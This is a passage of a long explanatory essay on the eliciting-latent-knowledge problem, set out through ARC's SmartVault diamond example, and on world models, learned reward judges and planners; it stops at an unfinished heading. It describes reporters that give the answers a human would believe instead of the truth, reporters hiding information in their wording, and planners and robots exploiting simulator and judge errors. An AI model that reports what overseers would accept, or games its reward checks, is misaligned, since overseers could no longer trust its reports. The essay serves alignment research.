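One prize-winning proposal was to penalise a reporter during training if its answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond. Raising the screen takes 1 second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, so the ninth takes about 3.9 milliseconds and the tenth about 2. A camera that takes a frame every 3.3 milliseconds, or 300 a second, will catch the screen moving on the ninth attempt, but the tenth can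 fall between two frames. The human simulator then reports a theft on the ninth attempt and a safe diamond on the tenth. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about both, since almost the same thing happened. In the notation of the two maps, c seems to be continuous and c* is not.

For this to work, engineers need a way to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is the change in the predictor's internal state, but this may not match the change in the world. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what that state represents. The direct translator would then be highly discontinuous, and the penalty might favour the human simulator. Small physical changes can also have large effects, as when a slightly faster ball ends up somewhere completely different a few seconds later. Engineers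 therefore need to know what the predictor's states mean before they can tell which are close together.

A simpler idea is to reward answers that vary. If two simulated worlds produce the same video but only one contains the diamond, the direct translator gives different answers for each, while the human simulator gives the same answer for both. According to the Alignment Research Center, a reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a "random seed". Suppose a person who saw a blurred video would be 70 per cent sure that the diamond is there. The reporter can answer "yes" for 70 per cent of the predictor's possible states and "no" for the rest, based on something irrelevant such as a number's last digit. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state, but they still don't depend on whether the diamond is there.

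Several prize-winners therefore rewarded answers for being useful to a second AI, for example by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. Random-looking answers would be hard for that AI to use. But a reporter could encode information in its choice of words, or in answers that nobody can check, such as claims about the dark side of the moon. Engineers can restrict the wording and leave out irrelevant questions. But the video often doesn't show whether someone has tampered with a camera, so a reporter could still encode information in its answer to that question.

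The other proposals tried to exploit further differences between the two reporters:

| Proposal | How a human simulator could still succeed |
|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter if engineers can easily adapt it to predict human behaviour | Its program could be so scrambled that nobody can adapt it to anything else |
| Let the reporter see only a few of the predictor's variables | The variables that settle what people will believe may be fewer than those that settle the truth |
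| Compress the predictor's state, keeping only what is needed to answer questions | The most compact summary may be of the worlds a person would consider possible |
| Change the predictor's state so that one answer changes, then check whether the other answers change sensibly | It could treat the change as a coded instruction to imagine a different situation |
| Start with a simple predictor and adapt the reporter slightly each time the predictor improves | The predictor may acquire a completely new way of representing the world, which takes more than a slight adaptation to translate |

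### The case for expecting honest answers

Christiano reports that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about AI safety expect capable enough models to generalise as intended. They think a system that already represents where the diamond is will naturally use that information when someone asks, and that predicting what a person would conclude from a video seems needlessly indirect. Christiano and colleagues agree that honest answering is plausible at first sight, and expect that a realistic form of regularisation would rule out absurd reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in a particular year.

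Several of the counterexamples, including the replies about random seeds, scrambled programs and better evaluators, assume that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. They are much weaker if this is seldom true in practice. Others make different assumptions, such as that the predictor's internal state doesn't change smoothly with the world. A system that has learned from human speech and pictures may well have an internal variable close to what people mean by "diamond", and c would then be short. But the same training would give the system a good model of people, which makes the human simulator simpler too. So the optimists may be right that honest answers are simple, but those answers may still not be the simplest way to fit the data.

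Christiano and colleagues look for possible failures without estimating how often they would occur. They reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. In their main case, the predictor and the human both reason with neat networks of variables. They call this a simplification and expect a real predictor to be much messier, but they doubt that this would make honest reporting easier to obtain. They also think an AI and its users are unlikely to disagree about fundamental physics as completely as in their simplest examples. They worry more about internal representations that have no short description in human terms, though they admit they don't know enough to be confident that such representations will arise.

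In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution for the worst case exists. He and his two co-authors were also unsure whether matching the AI's concepts to human ones made up half of the remaining difficulty or only a twentieth. Much of the rest could come from predictors that themselves learn or search for plans, because these may build further internal models that the reporter would also have to translate.

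If they had to use a powerful system before this problem was solved, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject any plan if one reporter reported tampering. A vote would be less safe, because several human simulators could outvote one direct translator. The rule works only if at least one reporter translates directly in the case at hand and none has learned to raise false alarms. Researchers can test how often the first condition holds by experimenting on trained models, but only in cases where they know the truth and the simulated observer does not.

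## Does it matter how people recognise things, or in what terms the AI thinks?

The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude, so its size and speed depend on how people reach their conclusions. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person watching the video works out a probability for every variable in a mental model of the world, which in the terms of the vision debate means inverting a generative model. But the evidence on human vision is also consistent with people mapping many images directly to categories. No one has tested how this would affect the two reporters, so the comparison is inferred from their definitions.

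### Predicting people who recognise things directly

Suppose people recognise things with a direct recogniser R, a learned mapping from an image to a label. The human simulator then only has to render the video O′(s′) from a simulated history s′ and compute R(O′(s′)). It doesn't need a prior over histories or a search for the history that best explains the video.

This weakens the argument from simplicity. That argument is strongest when the reporter has to answer only one kind of question, because the direct translator then shrinks, while a human simulator that contains a whole generative model does not. If people use R, the human simulator shrinks too. Suppose the AI already computes 1,000 visual features for each frame, and people's answers to "Is that a diamond?" are close to a weighted sum of them. At 16 bits per weight, the human simulator adds only 16,000 bits. Defining "diamond" in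 the simulation's own variables might take millions of bits.

The argument from speed is weakened more. It needs training cases in which a person's inference takes a lot of computation but the direct translator can look up the answer. Suppose the direct translator consults 10¹² variables, and a search of the human's model takes a million proposals of 10⁹ operations each, or 10¹⁵ in all. A penalty on computation then favours the direct translator. But if R takes a single pass of 10⁹ operations, the same penalty favours the human simulator by a factor of a thousand. Harder images wouldn't change this, because R does the same amount of computation on every image. People would get the hardest ones wrong, and engineers would have to leave those out of the training data.

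A human simulator that needed little computation would also strengthen the Alignment Research Center's scrambled-program counterexample, which relies on human simulation being much simpler and faster than translation.

Whether R came from a generative model makes little difference here. People who use amortised inference also have a fast mapping, which the human simulator can copy without modelling how scenes produce images. How hard people are to copy depends on whether they search as they look. Such a search seems unlikely for ordinary photographs, which people recognise at a glance, and more plausible for objects under cloth.

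### What is there to translate into?

A person's generative model can include a history in which a fake sits on the pedestal, so the map c can match the theft to that history. R only assigns labels, and it would label a perfect fake "diamond".

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives trees as an example of the same gap. People use some algorithm to decide whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool it. A system that predicts people benefits from modelling this algorithm, mistakes included, much more than from modelling what is "actually" a tree. People mean more by "tree" than whatever their algorithm accepts, since they would correct some of its answers after studying biology. According to the post, though, this correction might take extremely long or never settle on one answer.

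That worry seems exaggerated for "diamond", though it is reasonable for some words. A guard who recognises diamonds directly can still understand the sentence "a robber replaced it with glass". People have beliefs about hidden facts no matter how their visual systems work, so the state we translate into can be based on what they know rather than how they see.

The owner labels the SmartVault examples by studying a video and a plan. To predict those labels, the human simulator has to model how the owner reasons about doors, cameras and motives, which may add back much of the computation that direct recognition saves. Direct recognition therefore helps the human simulator most with questions that people answer at a glance, and least with those that take reasoning, such as "Has someone tampered with the camera?"

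The same post reports an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that the direct translator has a short description regardless of how people think. If 1,000 correct yes-or-no answers to questions that no person can yet answer were enough to single out the direct translator, the training program plus those 1,000 bits would specify it. The post responds that a short specification can involve a tremendous amount of computation, and that the direct translator could be very complicated as a neural network. This matters in practice because engineers can penalise a network's size or running time but not the length of its shortest possible description.

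### Four combinations of human and AI

The AI can also work in either way, which gives four cases.

| How the AI works | People recognise directly | People invert a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Maps the image to a label | It learns to copy R, including R's mistakes about fakes | It learns a fast approximation of people's inferences, which a perfect fake also defeats |
| Simulates the scene | The human simulator is cheap. The state to translate into has to come from people's general knowledge | The human simulator may be expensive. People's own model supplies a state to translate into |

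An AI that maps images to labels has no record of the swap, so a direct translator has nothing to read, and how people see affects only which mistakes the AI learns from their labels. An AI that simulates the scene has a record of the swap, but its reporter may not use it. Christiano and colleagues analysed the case in the bottom right, which is probably the more favourable of the two for honest reporting. If they found no reliable method there, finding one would be no easier if people recognised things directly.

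### An AI that models everything as quantum fields

The terms the AI uses to simulate the world mainly affect how long c is. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding layers between the human's physics and the AI's: first rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. With each layer, the number of people in a room becomes a more complicated function of the AI's variables. They call the example unrealistic and note that the layers can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity.

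AI safety researchers considered an extreme version of this example in a discussion that began with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 post in which John Wentworth looks for the one belief that best explains his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to end in catastrophe. Suppose an AI models the whole world, including every particle in every person, as quantum fields. It can predict everything people do and say, but no step in its calculations uses a human concept. Someone giving it an instruction would have to specify that instruction in terms of fields.

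One participant objected that such an AI could talk to people in their own terms, just as a physicist can solve a mechanics problem without relativity. The reply was that it doesn't need to, because it can simulate what would follow from each sound its loudspeaker could make and then make the sound with the best result. In an exam, it might score higher by predicting what the marker will accept than by working out what the questions mean. This is human simulation by brute force, with a physical simulation of the person in place of c*.

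If the AI's makers used those predictions to tell it to do only what a person would accept, the instruction would fail when no person was there. During training, someone gives a verdict on each case, and the AI learns to predict a physical event, such as a vibration in the air or a change in a computer's memory. When it later has to act where nobody gives a verdict, "what a person would accept" no longer refers to any event, so the AI falls back on whatever stand-in the training produced. For example, it may have learned to predict vibrations in the air in one part of a room. After the person leaves, those vibrations have nothing to do with approval. Tests on held-out examples would not reveal the problem, because a person supplied the answers to those too.

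The participants who disagreed had several replies:

- Training gives the AI a great deal of practice in reading human meanings out of its simulation. To predict the next word of a philosopher's book from quantum fields, it has to simulate the philosopher and then extract the words.
- A person can remain present to check what the AI does. Others answered that nobody can check every output of a widely used system.
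- Failures on new cases would be fairly obvious, and would cost the company money, so it would try to fix them.
- The trouble comes from the AI's near-omniscience, not from its unfamiliar terms. A system with ordinary concepts could also latch on to where its training documents are stored.

The reply about practice is the most convincing. Varied training should remove the crudest stand-ins, because one tied to the air in one room would fail as soon as a document came from somewhere else. But the AI practises predicting what people say, which makes it a better human simulator and doesn't help with c. Keeping a person present has the same limit. Even if the guard never leaves the monitor and the AI predicts the guard perfectly, the guard will still call the fake a diamond. Having the AI predict what the guard would say after hearing all the relevant facts brings back the translation problem,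 because something has to put those facts into words.

### Why different minds might share concepts

No real system could model a vault this way. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, and storing one byte for each would take ten billion terabytes. An AI has to summarise, and according to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world largely determines which summaries work well. If so, a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts, and c will be short for most of them.

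*Natural Latents* (2025) makes this idea precise. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different latent variables. The paper gives conditions that guarantee one agent's variable can be translated into the other's. For a stone cut in half, the first condition is that the variable accounts for everything the halves have in common, so once an agent knows that the stone is diamond, testing one half reveals nothing more about the other. The second is that either half alone is enough to reveal the variable.

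To prove the exact case, suppose the first agent's variable X meets the first condition and the second agent's variable Y meets the second. Once X is fixed, the two halves are independent. But Y can be read from either half, and the two readings always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing X also fixes Y. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, and translation works in both directions.

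The paper also gives reasons to expect many systems to represent such variables. A system that predicts one set of observations from another, and can carry only limited information between them, benefits from carrying only what both sets share. If a system's conclusions should not depend on any single input, it helps to use information that can be recovered from many inputs. The agents still have to find out which words go with which variables.

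The result depends on which parts of the world the agents compare. The two halves of a stone in a laboratory share a material, but two frames of a video share an appearance, and if the fake is perfect, neither frame reveals the material. Under the paper's conditions, the concept that a video predictor and a human viewer are most certain to share is therefore "looks like a diamond". This is an inference from the definitions, but it suggests that natural abstraction could hold and still favour the wrong concept when the shared evidence comes from a camera.

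There are also more general reasons to doubt that an AI would think in people's terms. *alignment as translation* notes that with unlimited information and computation, modelling the lowest level directly would give the best predictions. It argues that there is no reason to expect an AI to share people's levels of description except where the low-level structure determines them. A comment on *the plan 2025 update* suggests that high-level explanations look as they do because people can keep track of only a few causes at once. Nobody has an intuitive explanation of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, though a molecular simulation gives the answer. An AI that can track thousands of causes might have a useful concept for something people can only measure.

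Yudkowsky's comment on Wentworth's post is more specific than the view Wentworth attributes to him. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects human and AI concepts to differ more when they concern possible actions, and most when they are what he calls reflective concepts, such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. Ease is not a property of the environment, and an AI without anything like mental effort might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective.

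Another participant answers that anything that predicts people well has to represent what goes on inside them, including what they value. This seems right, and an AI that predicts people probably needs some variable for "easy for a person to understand". But it would use that variable to predict people, not to choose its own plans. As another comment notes, an AI that can predict how people would score an outcome need not aim for a high score.

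"Diamond" is one of the easier concepts on either view. A former colleague of Yudkowsky's recalls that he used to be fairly optimistic about this problem, partly because carbon atoms in a diamond are a stable concept. "Stolen" is harder, because it depends on ownership and consent, and "safe" depends on what the owner cares about. Wentworth sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about natural abstraction. Yudkowsky guesses that they disagree more about whether current training methods can reliably point an AI at any intended goal, even when a short translation exists.

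### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks trained separately should represent things in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they get larger.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. One standard measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the overall arrangement of the same items in two networks. It rises with the number of features in each network, even if the networks have nothing in common. For 1,000 images and random features, the expected score is about 0.2 when each network has 250 features and 0.5 when each has 1,000. Researchers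 also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which items in one network corresponded to which in the other, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, even between vision and language networks, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Two maps could similarly show the same towns as nearest to each town but give the country quite different shapes.

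Two later papers dispute how to read this result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that earlier comparisons varied both the scale of the structure and whether the measure used relations or numerical distances at once. It argues that networks converge in their structure of relations but not in their geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible criteria for agreement in a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement at the top of the lattice, but the evidence, overlap between neighbours, is near the bottom.

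Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, looked for convergence in systems that simulate. They trained predictors with the same design on five simulated tasks, such as finding a way through a maze or pushing an object into place. Each predictor received its images through a different vision network, which stayed fixed during training. Over ten rounds of training, the predictors that used vision transformers, a common modern design, mostly came to agree more about which states are neighbours. Their agreement usually fell when training began and then often recovered, so it was not simply inherited from the vision networks. The researchers also joined layers from two predictors with a small adapter, and several of these pairings lost little planning ability.

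The predictor that used ResNet, an older kind of vision network, did not converge with the others. It was also worse at most of the tasks. On one navigation task it succeeded 30 per cent of the time, while the best system succeeded 92 per cent. But in the maze it succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three of the larger transformer-based systems. So a simulator can be good enough for a task even if it organises its states differently from other simulators. None of these comparisons included people, and AIs could agree with each other without getting closer to human concepts. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post expects very capable AIs to arrive at similar models of the world, all of them different from ours.

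Even complete agreement in structure would not settle what a network's states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough, and raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a network has a state that occurs whenever the camera shows a diamond or a perfect fake. The state might represent diamonds and be mistaken about fakes, or it might correctly represent "diamond or fake". A person's brain may have a matching state with the same neighbours, but the match would not show which of the two either state represents. The paper suggests that a better account would look at how a system uses the state in a task. For the vault, that might mean checking whether the state changes when the diamond changes but the picture stays the same.

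### How simple is the translation in practice?

Engineers would have the easiest job if the human concept were a weighted sum of the AI's features. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) shows that such a linear translation can be enough to model a human evaluator, provided it also fits what the person believes about each observation. The paper notes a resemblance to sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of features that people can interpret.

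In 2024, some readers of Wentworth's post took the first large sets of these features as strong evidence that language models share human concepts. The lead author on OpenAI's GPT-4 study urged caution. One unit in GPT-2 seemed to respond to the word "stop", but it did not respond to most uses of the word, and it turned out to respond to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". A set of 16 million features for GPT-4 captured only a small part of what the model was using, equivalent to about 10 per cent of its training computation. These results show that some features have recognisable meanings, but a feature's name can be wrong in the unusual cases where faithful use matters.

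### Teaching vision networks to group things as people do

Researchers at Google DeepMind measured how far vision networks differ from people, then reduced the difference. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes the test, in which a person or network is given three pictures and picks the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision networks pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

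The full study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The researchers first trained a small adapter on top of a large vision network, using human choices about a few thousand images. The resulting "teacher" predicted 61.7 per cent of people's choices in new cases, close to the estimated maximum of 66.67 per cent, which is below 100 because people disagree with one another. The researchers then used the teacher to generate millions of similar choices about a much larger collection of images, and retrained other networks on them.

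They tested the networks on new human choices at three levels. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the choice requires | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Finding the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

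The researchers scored the retrained networks against the majority's choice, which is more consistent than any one person's, so the networks could score higher than the rate at which people agree with one another. Before retraining, the weakest network was barely better than guessing on broad categories, although several networks were excellent at category boundaries. A network can therefore label pictures very well without grouping the labelled things as people do. One ordinary classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after retraining it placed them with other animals.

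The retraining also helped the networks with other tasks. They improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to learn each category from a single labelled image. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of natural photographs that usually mislead networks. Their uncertainty also matched people's better. On broad categories, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and how long people took to choose rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

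These results are evidence that ordinary training doesn't give networks a human-like arrangement of concepts, but that a modest amount of human data could close the gap, at least for everyday objects. Closing it could make c shorter, because a system that groups lizards with animals needs less translation to answer a question about animals.

But the network was trained to match human judgements of photographs. People shown a diamond, a perfect fake and a brick will pick the brick as the odd one out, so a network trained to match their choices will place the fake beside the diamond. The training that brings a network's concepts closer to people's therefore also gives it a better model of what people would say.

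## Where do present world models attach words and rewards to what they simulate?

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents the state of the world and predicts how it will change. The SmartVault's predictor is a hypothetical world model, but engineers now use real ones to train robots, game-playing agents and self-driving cars. They need some way to tell which simulated futures people would want.

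*World Models* (2026), a survey, traces the idea back to a control system of Jürgen Schmidhuber's, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 neural version made the idea influential in deep learning. By autumn 2026, companies were selling products based on world models. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), which opened for early access on 1 September, turns photographs into video and explicit three-dimensional scenes. In June, the carmaker NIO sent a driving system built around a world model to more than 700,000 users, according to *扶稳坐好，世界模型，元年已到*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体.

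### Four places to look for "the diamond is back"

Suppose a robot arm has to put a diamond back on its pedestal and is choosing between two movements. Its world model predicts the outcome of each. The system then has to check whether the diamond is back on its pedestal in each predicted outcome, and it might do this in any of four places.

The first is the latent state, a list of numbers that summarises what the system has seen so far. Agents in the Dreamer family predict how this list will change with each action, without having to draw a picture. A small network called a reward head predicts the reward at each imagined step, and a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule that combines them:

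V_t^λ = r̂_t + γ [ (1 − λ) V(z_{t+1}) + λ V_{t+1}^λ ]

Here r̂_t is the predicted reward, V(z_{t+1}) is the critic's estimate for the next latent state, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. The number λ sets how much the agent relies on imagined rewards further ahead instead of the critic. Suppose γ is 0.9, λ is 0.5 and neither movement earns an immediate reward. For the first movement, the critic's estimate is 0.6 and the imagined return from the next step is 1, so its value is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.72. For the second, these are 0.2 and 0, so its value is 0.09. Training makes the first movement more likely, even if the 0.72 is wrong because the reward head predicted a diamond's reward for glass.

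*Dream to Remember* (2026) describes one way to train such a head. For each task, the researchers used recorded demonstrations to train a classifier to separate latent states after the task was complete from a sample of the others. The imagined reward is 1 if the classifier detects success and 0 if not. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the end of a demonstration from the rest, which might be the diamond on the pedestal or the arm moving away. The researchers did not train a reward model for a second world model because they judged its simulations too inaccurate for a robot to learn in.

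The second place is the predicted features. V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and LeWM don't need a word or a reward. The user supplies a photograph of the goal, an encoder turns it into features, and the system searches for actions predicted to produce the closest features. In the released versions of DINO-WM and LeWM, the planner tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the best 30, samples new ones like them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The arm would make the movement whose predicted result is most like the photograph, even if the object were a perfect glass copy, because a copy in the right position would match the photograph exactly.

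The third place is the rendered video. In *VLAW* (2026), the world model generates a video of the robot's attempt, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judges whether the robot completed the instruction. That judgment serves as the reward. The researchers found the off-the-shelf judge too inaccurate, so they retrained it on real attempts that they had marked as successes or failures when resetting the robot. In World-VLA-Loop, described in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), the world model itself predicts both the frames and a yes-or-no reward.

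The fourth is a set of named variables. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) adds these to an agent that navigates towards landmarks. The variables record whether the target's location is known, its direction and distance, and how old this information is. When the agent simulates a movement, it updates these values and passes them to both the reward head and the network that chooses actions. If the target is 4 m straight ahead and the agent simulates a 1 m step forward, the distance becomes 3 m. With a full physics engine, an engineer could write the test for the arm directly, for example by checking that the object called "diamond" is within a centimetre of the top of the pedestal.

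| Where the system looks | Example | What counts as success | Is there an observer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent state | *Dream to Remember* | A learned score | Not in the decision, but possibly in the training labels |
| Predicted features | DINO-WM | Closeness to a goal photograph | No judge, but the goal is what a camera would record |
| Rendered video | *VLAW* | A judge's answer about the video | Yes |
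| Named variables | *Perception into Imagination* | A score based partly on the values of the variables | Not in the decision, but a detector fills in the values from images |

A system that judges rendered video uses its simulation only to produce a picture, as the human simulator's map c* does. If a swap happens off camera in the simulation, the judge has no access to it. Engineers had good reason to choose this design, because vision-language models already connect pictures with words.

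A reward head on the latent state could learn the direct translation, c, but whether it does depends heavily on the labels. In a video game, the game's own program awards the points without relying on how things look. In *VLAW*, the people resetting the robot could presumably see more of the table than its camera did. A head trained on people's judgements of the camera's video would lack that advantage.

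### Do the simulations obey physics?

Even a perfect translation is useless if the simulated state is wrong. One way to check the state is to test whether generated videos obey physical laws. The best-known test, Physics-IQ, uses 66 real experiments, such as a ball hitting a row of dominoes, each filmed twice from three angles. The generator gets a description and the opening (up to three seconds of video, or just one frame) and must produce the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the result matches the real footage in where, when and how much movement occurs, and in its pixels. The original study found that realistic-looking videos were not much more likely to be physically accurate.

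In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the Physics-IQ benchmark and found problems in more than half of its 198 test cases. Some descriptions were wrong or left out information that no one could guess, and some recordings contained irrelevant movement. Given the original description of a rubber duck on a table, one generator added a hand that touched the duck. When the researchers fixed these problems and rescored six generators, Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and four of the fifteen pairs of generators changed order. Small differences in score on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence of which system models physics better.

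Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, measured relations that should hold in any correct video, so they needed no reference videos. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at its starting height should rise a quarter as far as it travels horizontally, whatever its speed. They tested eight generators on 40 such tasks, with 1,280 videos in total. The best, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100 and the worst 18.81. Animations they had programmed to obey the laws of physics scored 97.53 on the physical measurements, so measurement error probably doesn't fully explain the low scores.

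Scores varied widely between tasks. All eight generators scored above 93 on water settling at the same level in connected vessels. On free fall, the average score was only 26.61, even though every video passed the check that objects stayed consistent and visible, which alone can contribute 15 points. A dropped ball should fall 1, 4 and 9 units of distance after 1, 2 and 3 units of time, but a video can look fine even if the ball doesn't follow this pattern.

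The generators did worst on melting ice with a stone inside, where none earned any points for physics. The floating ice holds the stone up, so the stone displaces its own weight of water. Once the stone sinks, it displaces only its own volume of water, which is less, so the water level should fall. The right answer depends on a hidden object's density, which is the kind of fact a world model would need to track in the vault.

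Gao and colleagues also tested how well a vision-language model could judge the videos. For each of 917 pairs, a human rater decided which video was more physically correct, or that the two were equal. The model agreed with the rater 43.4 per cent of the time, the team's own measurements 51.6 per cent, and a second person 56.6 per cent. The model is clearly worse, but people aren't very reliable judges of these videos either.

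### Accurate predictions from the wrong variables

A generator's drawing of a scene may be better or worse than its representation of that scene. To assess the representation separately, researchers need a problem whose true state they know. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found*. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, and its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance.

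The researchers then gave the network a little extra training to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, though the task should have been easy for a network using Newtonian mechanics, where force follows simply from masses and distances. A program that searched for the formula that best described the predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

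They found something similar with networks trained on moves in the board game Othello. When they retrained one to reproduce the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board matched those on the real one. The network had apparently kept enough information about the board to predict the next move and lost the rest. The same could happen in the vault. If a diamond and a fake lead to the same frames from then on, training on frames does nothing to make a world model distinguish them, and a direct translator would have no information about which one is there.

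*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the failure with orbits depends on how the network receives its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain coordinates and added noise during training, which made long predictions much more stable.

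How precisely the networks represented the orbit's shape and the force depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a simple weighted sum of the network's internal activity gave the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly (R² about 0.998) but the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only two positions, it gave the force almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less precisely. The first network works more like Kepler, who fitted curves to orbits, and the second more like Newton.

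The Kepler-like network predicted better, so an engineer who chose the world model with the lowest prediction error would get the one in which "force" is harder to find. The difference would matter if a rocket fired its engine, because the ellipse fitted to its past positions would no longer apply. The two studies are compatible. Liu and colleagues showed that a simplified version of the task can produce a network that contains the force, while Vafa and colleagues tested which quantities a network relies on when it learns something new.

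### Plans that work only in the simulation

A planner amplifies the effect of a world model's errors because it searches for the action sequence that scores best. Suppose one sequence in a thousand looks far better in the simulation than it would be in reality. A random sample of 300 sequences has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of these, and a sample of 9,000 would include nine on average.

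Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example*, carried out the planner's best plan after every round of search. On a task in which an agent must go through a door in a wall, plans made with the world model DINO-WM reached the goal 56 per cent of the time after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. In one case, the model predicted success but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven later failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved earlier in the search. The other six failed on at most 8 per cent.

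On the wall task, the predicted distance from the goal was no better than guessing at telling failed plans from successful ones. The predicted final state also nearly always looked like a real one, so a judge who saw only that state would probably have approved the failed plans.

Tian and colleagues traced much of the trouble on this task to a mistake in the training data, where the agent moved twice as far in the pictures as in the recorded positions. Correcting it raised success from 39 to 82 per cent. They also raised success to 76 per cent without correcting the data, by training a small network to estimate the movement between successive predicted states and penalising plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. With frequent replanning, the ordinary planner reached 88 per cent on this task and the planner with the penalty 89, though the penalty still raised success from 70 to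 81 per cent on a task with a robot arm and a cube.

Robots trained in a simulation face the same danger. *WoVR* (2026) shows a world model simulating a successful grasp when the real robot misses the object, and warns that training on such cases rewards the robot for exploiting the error. *StressDream* (2026) finds that ordinary simulations often leave out failures that could happen, and steers the simulated video towards them. *HaWMPO* (2026) reduces the reward from simulations that a second model scores as unreliable, but that model relies on hand-picked warning signs and may miss other errors.

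*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if one way of acting scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible ways of acting is large. Under a weaker definition, it derives how far ahead a system can plan safely.

### Videos that fool the judge

In those cases the simulation itself was wrong. A judge can also give credit that the video doesn't support. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, found this when they used rewards to train video generators for robotics. Videos could score well when they hid mistakes behind blur or shadow, simplified the background, or appeared to complete the task while breaking physical laws. Videos with hardly any movement could also score well, since there was less to go wrong.

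The researchers then tested several judges on 60 clips in which the robot failed or the video didn't show enough to tell whether it had succeeded. Two existing reward models gave all 60 a positive score. This count is a little harsh on them, because any score above zero was an error and neither model seems to give zeros readily. But two vision-language models given the scoring criteria also gave credit to 50 and 57 of the clips.

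Their own judge first describes the video without being given the robot's task, so that the task is less likely to bias the description. It then lists what the task requires, rechecks doubtful frames, and gives zero if the robot failed or if an essential step isn't visible. This procedure reduced the errors to 0 and 3. Most of the improvement came from the rule about giving zero, since the same system without that rule still credited 48 and 51 clips.

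These numbers probably overstate how good the new judge is, because the labels came from an automatic process and the researchers had used the same clips during development. Training against the two older reward models barely raised the rewards and barely improved the videos. The experiment is therefore good evidence that visual judges give credit too easily, but weaker evidence that training will reliably find the worst cases.

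A stricter judge helps when evidence is missing, but not in the SmartVault example, where the video shows everything the task requires and the evidence is false. None of these studies includes the full example, in which the world model correctly represents a swap and the judge misses it.

### Should people be able to read the world model?

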